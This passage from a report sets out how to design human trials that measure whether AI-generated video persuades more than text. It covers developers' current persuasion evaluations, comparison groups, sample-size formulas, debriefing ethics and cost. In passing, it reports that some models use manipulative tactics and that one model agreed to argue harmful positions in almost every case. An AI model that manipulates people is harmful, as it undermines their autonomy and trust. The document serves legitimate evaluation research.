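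Demand effects are less of a problem when both groups receive the same accusation and answer the same questions, because guessing the study's purpose should affect both about equally. They matter more in truthiness experiments, where each person sees claims with and without photographs and can notice the difference. A question about credibility may also remind viewers of deepfakes more than it reminds readers of false text. If this effect has grown as deepfakes have become better known, it could explain part of the IPIE's trend even if people still respond to video in their feeds as they did before.

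The age of the AI models affects results for text as well as video. Three of the seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the average across all seven showed no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Later models persuaded people more than elite debaters did. Better generators could therefore make both text and video more persuasive, so an old estimate of the gap between them may be too high or too low.

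The samples are also geographically narrow. Wang's *A systematic review of empirical research on deepfakes* examined 163 studies and found that most came from Western countries. Valenzuela and Herasimenka say the IPIE's evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe. The largest gap in believability in the table comes from India, but the choice of hoaxes may explain it just as well as the country does.

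Fears may also differ between regions. Loth and Pahl found that experts outside the European Union rated voice cloning in finance as significantly more threatening than experts inside it did. No estimate in the table covers a cloned voice asking a relative for money.

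## How to test the persuasiveness of multimodal models

Some cells in the table of effect sizes are empty, and many of the others are for fakes that newer generators have surpassed. A company about to release a video generator therefore can't look up how persuasive its clips will be. It would have to test them on people, and the tests developers have published so far would need several changes.

### What developers test now

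OpenAI and Google have tested models on members of the public. The table covers two trials in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and nine in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026).

| Model | People | What they read or heard | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
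| GPT-4o, text | Not given | Articles and chatbot conversations | Articles by professional writers | Opinions on political topics |
| GPT-4o, voice | Over 3,800 | Recorded clips and spoken conversations | Human speakers | Hypothetical party preference, at once and a week later |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 610 | Chatbot conversations | Flashcards with arguments | Opinion, and willingness to donate or sign a petition |
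| Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 | 10,101 | Chatbot conversations | Flashcards with arguments | Opinion, a commitment in principle and one involving money |

Before GPT-4o's release, people testing it for flaws worried that falsehoods might persuade more when spoken aloud, especially with emotion. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of text and voice in separate trials. GPT-4o's written articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than professional articles, though they did better in three of twelve cases. Its recorded clips moved opinions 78% as much as human recordings, and its live conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated text a medium risk, by a small margin, and voice a low risk. But these trials can't show whether speech or text persuades more, because OpenAI changed the method between them and the voice trial measured party preferences, which are probably harder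 to shift than opinions on a single topic.

OpenAI no longer includes persuasion in the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it now relies instead on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, does list harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of only the other three, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand. It therefore seems to read the Code as letting a company release a model without testing its persuasiveness on people.

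Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts through interactions with people, and so add to severe harm. A generated clip that Harwick residents see in a news feed may fall outside this definition, because they never interact with the model that made it. Google considers modality when deciding whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another assessment. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind will next study how "audio, video, and image inputs" contribute to manipulation. "Inputs" could mean what users show the model, so this research may not cover generated video either.

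xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses. Akbulut and colleagues report that public documents from several companies, including Anthropic and Meta, refer to manipulation or related ideas.

Academic researchers have run human trials in other modalities, including the spoken conversations and talking avatars covered earlier. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with an AI agent that tried to change their view on a political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same instructions and randomly assigned it a male- or female-sounding voice. The choice of voice made no overall difference to persuasiveness. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), 765 people in the United States, India and Singapore each looked at 30 posts in one or more modalities and answered questions about belief and sharing.

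None of these OpenAI and Google documents describes a trial that compared a model's text with the same model's images or video. The wider literature on AI persuasion also tends to focus on text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven experiments as a representative sample, and none used images or video.

Some tests of "persuasion" don't measure whether people change their beliefs. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) measures how often six language models reverse a yes-or-no answer under pressure. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models agree to argue for harmful positions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests. OpenAI's figures on its image filters also show what a model will produce, not what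 viewers believe afterwards.

How often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but saw no evidence that it changed more minds. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

### Which versions to compare

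Suppose a developer wants to know how much more persuasive its new generator would make the false story about the Harwick mayor. It could randomly assign people to one of seven groups: no story, matched text, a best-effort article, matched text with a stock photograph, matched text with a generated illustration, a cheapfake, or a generated clip. The table shows what each comparison would measure.

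| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Generated clip or matched text | The effect of modality when the information is the same |
| Generated clip or best-effort article | What a propagandist gains by choosing video |
| Generated clip or cheapfake | What AI adds to ordinary editing |
| Text with a generated illustration or a stock photograph | What AI adds when the picture proves nothing |
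| Text with a stock photograph or text alone | The effect of adding any related picture |
| Any version or no story | The effect of the whole accusation |

A test of video needs two written versions for comparison, whereas a text-only test can use one. The first is matched text, which makes the same arguments as the video, so that the trial doesn't confuse modality with other differences. Nobody would publish that text, so the test also needs a best-effort article, which may contain extra arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found almost no difference in persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compared AI with campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to them. Neither result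 isolates the effect of video, because a chatbot conversation differs from an advertisement in more than modality.

If the cheapfake does as much damage as the generated clip, the generator mainly makes such fakes cheaper and easier to produce. A policy of limiting how many clips each user can make might then help more than one of limiting their realism. The two illustrated versions check for any truthiness effect, which a test of deceptive images alone would miss.

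Comparing a clip with text doesn't show which feature of the clip matters. *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* (Sui, 2026) tests individual features. In two preregistered experiments, Sui used AI to make videos of a political candidate whose face, voice and message stayed the same while the visual style or the script's way of relating to viewers changed. An actor would struggle to do this, because delivery varies from take to take. Neither an influencer's look nor an influencer's way of talking made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. Yet in Sui's analysis of 16,572 Instagram videos from candidates for state legislatures, videos with informal visuals got more engagement, so a test that measured only engagement could have favoured a style that made the candidate seem less competent.

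Sui compared videos only with other videos. A developer could extend the method by keeping the mayor's words and synthetic voice fixed and presenting them as audio alone, with a still portrait, with a moving face, and with the full scene in the car park. If belief rose only with the full scene, the depicted event would explain the effect better than the sight of someone speaking.

A set of stories taken only from existing videos, as in the Indian WhatsApp experiment, may favour video. It would be fairer to take half the stories from written hoaxes and half from video hoaxes, then convert each into the other format.

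Xue and colleagues have a useful procedure for building such a set. They matched AI-generated clips with human-made footage of similar scenes, tested 58 candidates on 100 people, and kept 21 pairs. They also screened the clips for realism, so the set doesn't represent a generator's typical output. A propagandist would probably also pick the best of several attempts, while a casual user might post the first. A developer should therefore test both unselected and hand-picked clips and report the results separately.

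### What to ask, and when

Google's trials measured opinions and behaviour. A test of fake images and video also needs to measure believability, misperceptions and false memories separately, because a clip can shift viewers' beliefs even when they doubt it, as the deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen did.

Different measures of persuasion can give different results in text conversations too. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 Italians who chatted with a language model once a week for four weeks about topics such as climate change. After each chat, participants rated their conviction in their original position and how far the chat had changed their opinion. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity. Conviction stayed fairly stable after repeated chats. Data on the participants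 and their conversations explained 34% of the variation in reported opinion change but 24% of the variation in how people divided the money, which suggests that these two measures captured different things.

Question order can change the answers, because asking whether a clip is real reminds viewers that it may be fake. Researchers should start by asking about opinions and beliefs about the mayor, without mentioning the story. They can then ask what people remember, and leave believability until last.

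A follow-up a week or more later would test for false memories and show whether video's effect outlasts text's. The GPT-4o voice trial included one, and by then the effects were close to zero (0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips). Some participants also drop out of studies with repeated sessions. Of the 2,545 people Carrillo and colleagues invited, 814 completed all four chats. If people who watched a fake drop out more often than people who read one, the groups that return are no longer comparable.

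Many people will see generated video with a label, or read a correction later. The developer could therefore show the label it plans to use to half of the text group and half of the video group. After the first set of questions, everyone could read a fact-check and answer again. The developer should then report separately how much of the false belief and how much of the damage to the mayor's ratings remain, since a correction can undo one without the other.

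### How many people a test needs

If each person sees one version, a standard rule gives the size of each group:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (80% power).

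In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, video's advantage over text in believability was about 0.27 SD, which takes about 220 people per group to detect. Its advantage in changing attitudes, measured with political advertisements, was 0.08 SD, which takes 2,500 people per group, more than eleven times as many.

Suppose the developer recruits 220 people per group and uses them to test attitudes as well. If video's true advantage is 0.08 SD, the trial has only about a 13% chance of detecting it. Otherwise, the developer would report no significant difference, which many readers would take to mean no difference. Even an estimate of 0.08 SD would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.27, which includes both a small disadvantage for video and an advantage more than three times the true one.

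Google's 2025 trial found no significant difference in success between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if 421 people talked with each model, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 SD or more, which is 6 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 30. The newer model could therefore have been noticeably more persuasive without the trial detecting it.

To show that video adds nothing important, the developer should decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If the limit is 0.08 SD in either direction and the true difference is zero, a common version of this test, which uses a 90% interval, needs about 2,700 people per group.

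Asking for opinions both before and after the story reduces these numbers, because it removes much of the lasting difference between people:

people per group ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here r is the correlation between people's answers before and after. If r is 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.08 SD takes 900 people per group instead of 2,500. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions twice, as did Google. Measuring twice suits topics like the Harwick housing scheme or a well-known politician. But nobody has a prior opinion of an invented mayor, and asking in advance whether a real mayor takes bribes would plant the idea.

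Each person could also see several stories, some as video and some as text, in a random order. People who trust everything would then raise the scores for both formats equally. Suppose each person sees two stories in each format and isn't asked about them beforehand, and a person's answers to different stories correlate at 0.3. Detecting a difference of 0.08 SD would then take about 875 people in total instead of 5,000.

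This calculation assumes that video has the same advantage for every story. If the advantage varies, the number of stories matters too:

people in total ≈ (1 − c) ÷ (d²/8 − s²/k)

In this formula, c is the correlation (0.3), s is how much video's advantage varies between stories, and k is the number of stories. The table assumes that s is 0.15 SD, as in the earlier invented example, and that video's true average advantage is 0.08 SD. Each person still sees only four stories.

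| Stories in the test | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough |
| 40 | 2,950 |
| 60 | 1,650 |
| 120 | 1,150 |

A test with 28 or fewer stories could not reach 80% power with any number of participants, because the average would depend too heavily on which stories the developer chose. Large sets are practical, at least for text. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments covered more than 700 political issues, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

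If each person sees several stories, someone who spots one fake may distrust the next, and switching formats between stories could create the contrast that the truthiness effect seems to depend on. The developer can check for both problems by separately analysing responses to each person's first story, though that result will be less precise.

### Letting people choose or reply

In all these comparisons, the researcher chooses what people see. Another group should scroll through a feed and open what they like. The Harwick story should appear as text for some of them and as video for others. About 700 people per version would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who open the story.

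Measuring attitudes in the same feed would be much harder. If one person in five opens the story, a difference of 0.08 SD among those who open it shrinks to 0.016 SD across everyone, and the test needs 62,500 people per group. It would be cheaper to ask people which items they would open and then randomly assign them a format regardless of their answers. The developer could then estimate video's effect among people who would have chosen to watch.

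Models that hold conversations need the four-group test described earlier, which varies both whether the exchange is interactive and whether it uses video or text. With 1,250 people in each group, the developer could detect an average advantage of 0.08 SD for video by comparing the two groups that saw a face with the two that read text. With the same 5,000 people, the developer could also detect an advantage of that size for conversation by comparing the two interactive groups with the other two.

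Testing whether a face adds more to a conversation than to a fixed message would take far more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting an extra 0.08 SD would take about 5,000 people in each of four groups, or 20,000 in all. A smaller trial could show that conversation and video each increase persuasion, but not whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

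### Fakes that are safe to show

A realistic test has to deceive people, and measuring the effect later leaves them deceived in the meantime. For the GPT-4o voice trial, OpenAI recruited people only in US states without a close Senate race. After the follow-up a week later, it played them clips that argued for the opposite side. Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz on what had happened. The Irish deepfake experiment suggests that a debriefing can work, but it may not work for every fake.

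Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm, so they measure small effects as a sign of larger risks. This leaves the most serious cases untested. King says Google DeepMind is still working out how to ethically study manipulation involving deeply held personal beliefs.

Using a fictional politician protects real people, but participants may then treat a fake confession as part of a story. As a compromise, researchers could ask a real public figure for permission to show a harmless falsehood, such as a factory visit that never took place. That would test whether people believe and remember the event, but it would reveal little about how a scandal changes votes.

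### AI judges and ageing models

Developers could save money by asking an AI model to predict how people would respond. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person's view changes, and that simulated users are useful only as far as they resemble real ones. A model may also judge video differently from people, catching flaws they miss or overlooking a strange smile they would notice at once. Unless instructed to, it won't skip a boring clip as a person might.

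Human ratings can help check an AI judge. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* has ratings for 8,925 posts, but only three to five people rated each one, too few to tell how believable any single post is. An AI judge could more safely help choose 60 stories from several hundred candidates, with the study's results still coming from people.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Frantzi and colleagues fixed the versions of the models behind their voice system so that every participant talked with the same system. This made the comparison fair, but the language model, from November 2024, was almost two years old when the paper appeared.

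A developer can partly separate the effect of a new video generator from changes in the public by keeping the stories, texts and questionnaire the same in every trial and changing only the clips. Each new trial should include a group that sees the previous generator's clips. If the new clips shift beliefs much more than the old ones among similar people tested at the same time, the generator is the likely cause. If the developer compared the new clips only with last year's results, they could mistake a change in public suspicion for a change in the technology.

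### Whether the test is worth its cost

With 2,500 people in each of the seven groups, the Harwick test would need 17,500 participants. At the $15 an hour that Gallegos and colleagues paid, a 15-minute session costs $3.75 per person and the whole test about $66,000, before platform fees, follow-ups and staff. Measuring opinions beforehand could reduce the test to 6,300 people and about $24,000, so paying participants is probably not the main obstacle for a large company. Preparing dozens of stories in six versions each takes skilled work, and that work could delay a release or finish after the model is out of date.

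OpenAI's preference for monitoring suggests a deeper objection, that a persuasiveness score is a poor predictor of the harm a model will do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes covert influence campaigns that the company's investigators found, and notes that the people behind them typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. A campaign's reach depends on those accounts as well as on the generated clip.

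Monitoring can't replace a trial. OpenAI can see what its users generate, but not what viewers come to believe. A company can't monitor the use of a model whose weights it has released. Monitoring also starts after release, too late to inform the decision to release. A large trial is most worthwhile when a new capability, such as live video conversation, might have a much greater effect than current estimates suggest. A smaller test is probably enough for a slightly sharper version of an existing generator.

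The smallest useful test compares how believable people find the new generator's clips, the previous generator's clips and matched text, with about 220 people per group. Testing which items people open in a feed takes about 1,400 people in total. Several developers could share the four groups that don't depend on whose model is being tested, which are no story, matched text, text with a stock photograph, and the cheapfake. Five developers working separately would need 35 groups of 2,500 people, or 87,500 in total. Sharing those four groups would reduce this to 19 groups and 47,500 people, if the developers recruited everyone at the same time. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its own trials, which others could adapt.

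None of these smaller tests could show that video has no extra effect on attitudes. A developer who reports "no significant difference" from one of them should also report the confidence interval, so readers can see how large an effect the test could have missed.
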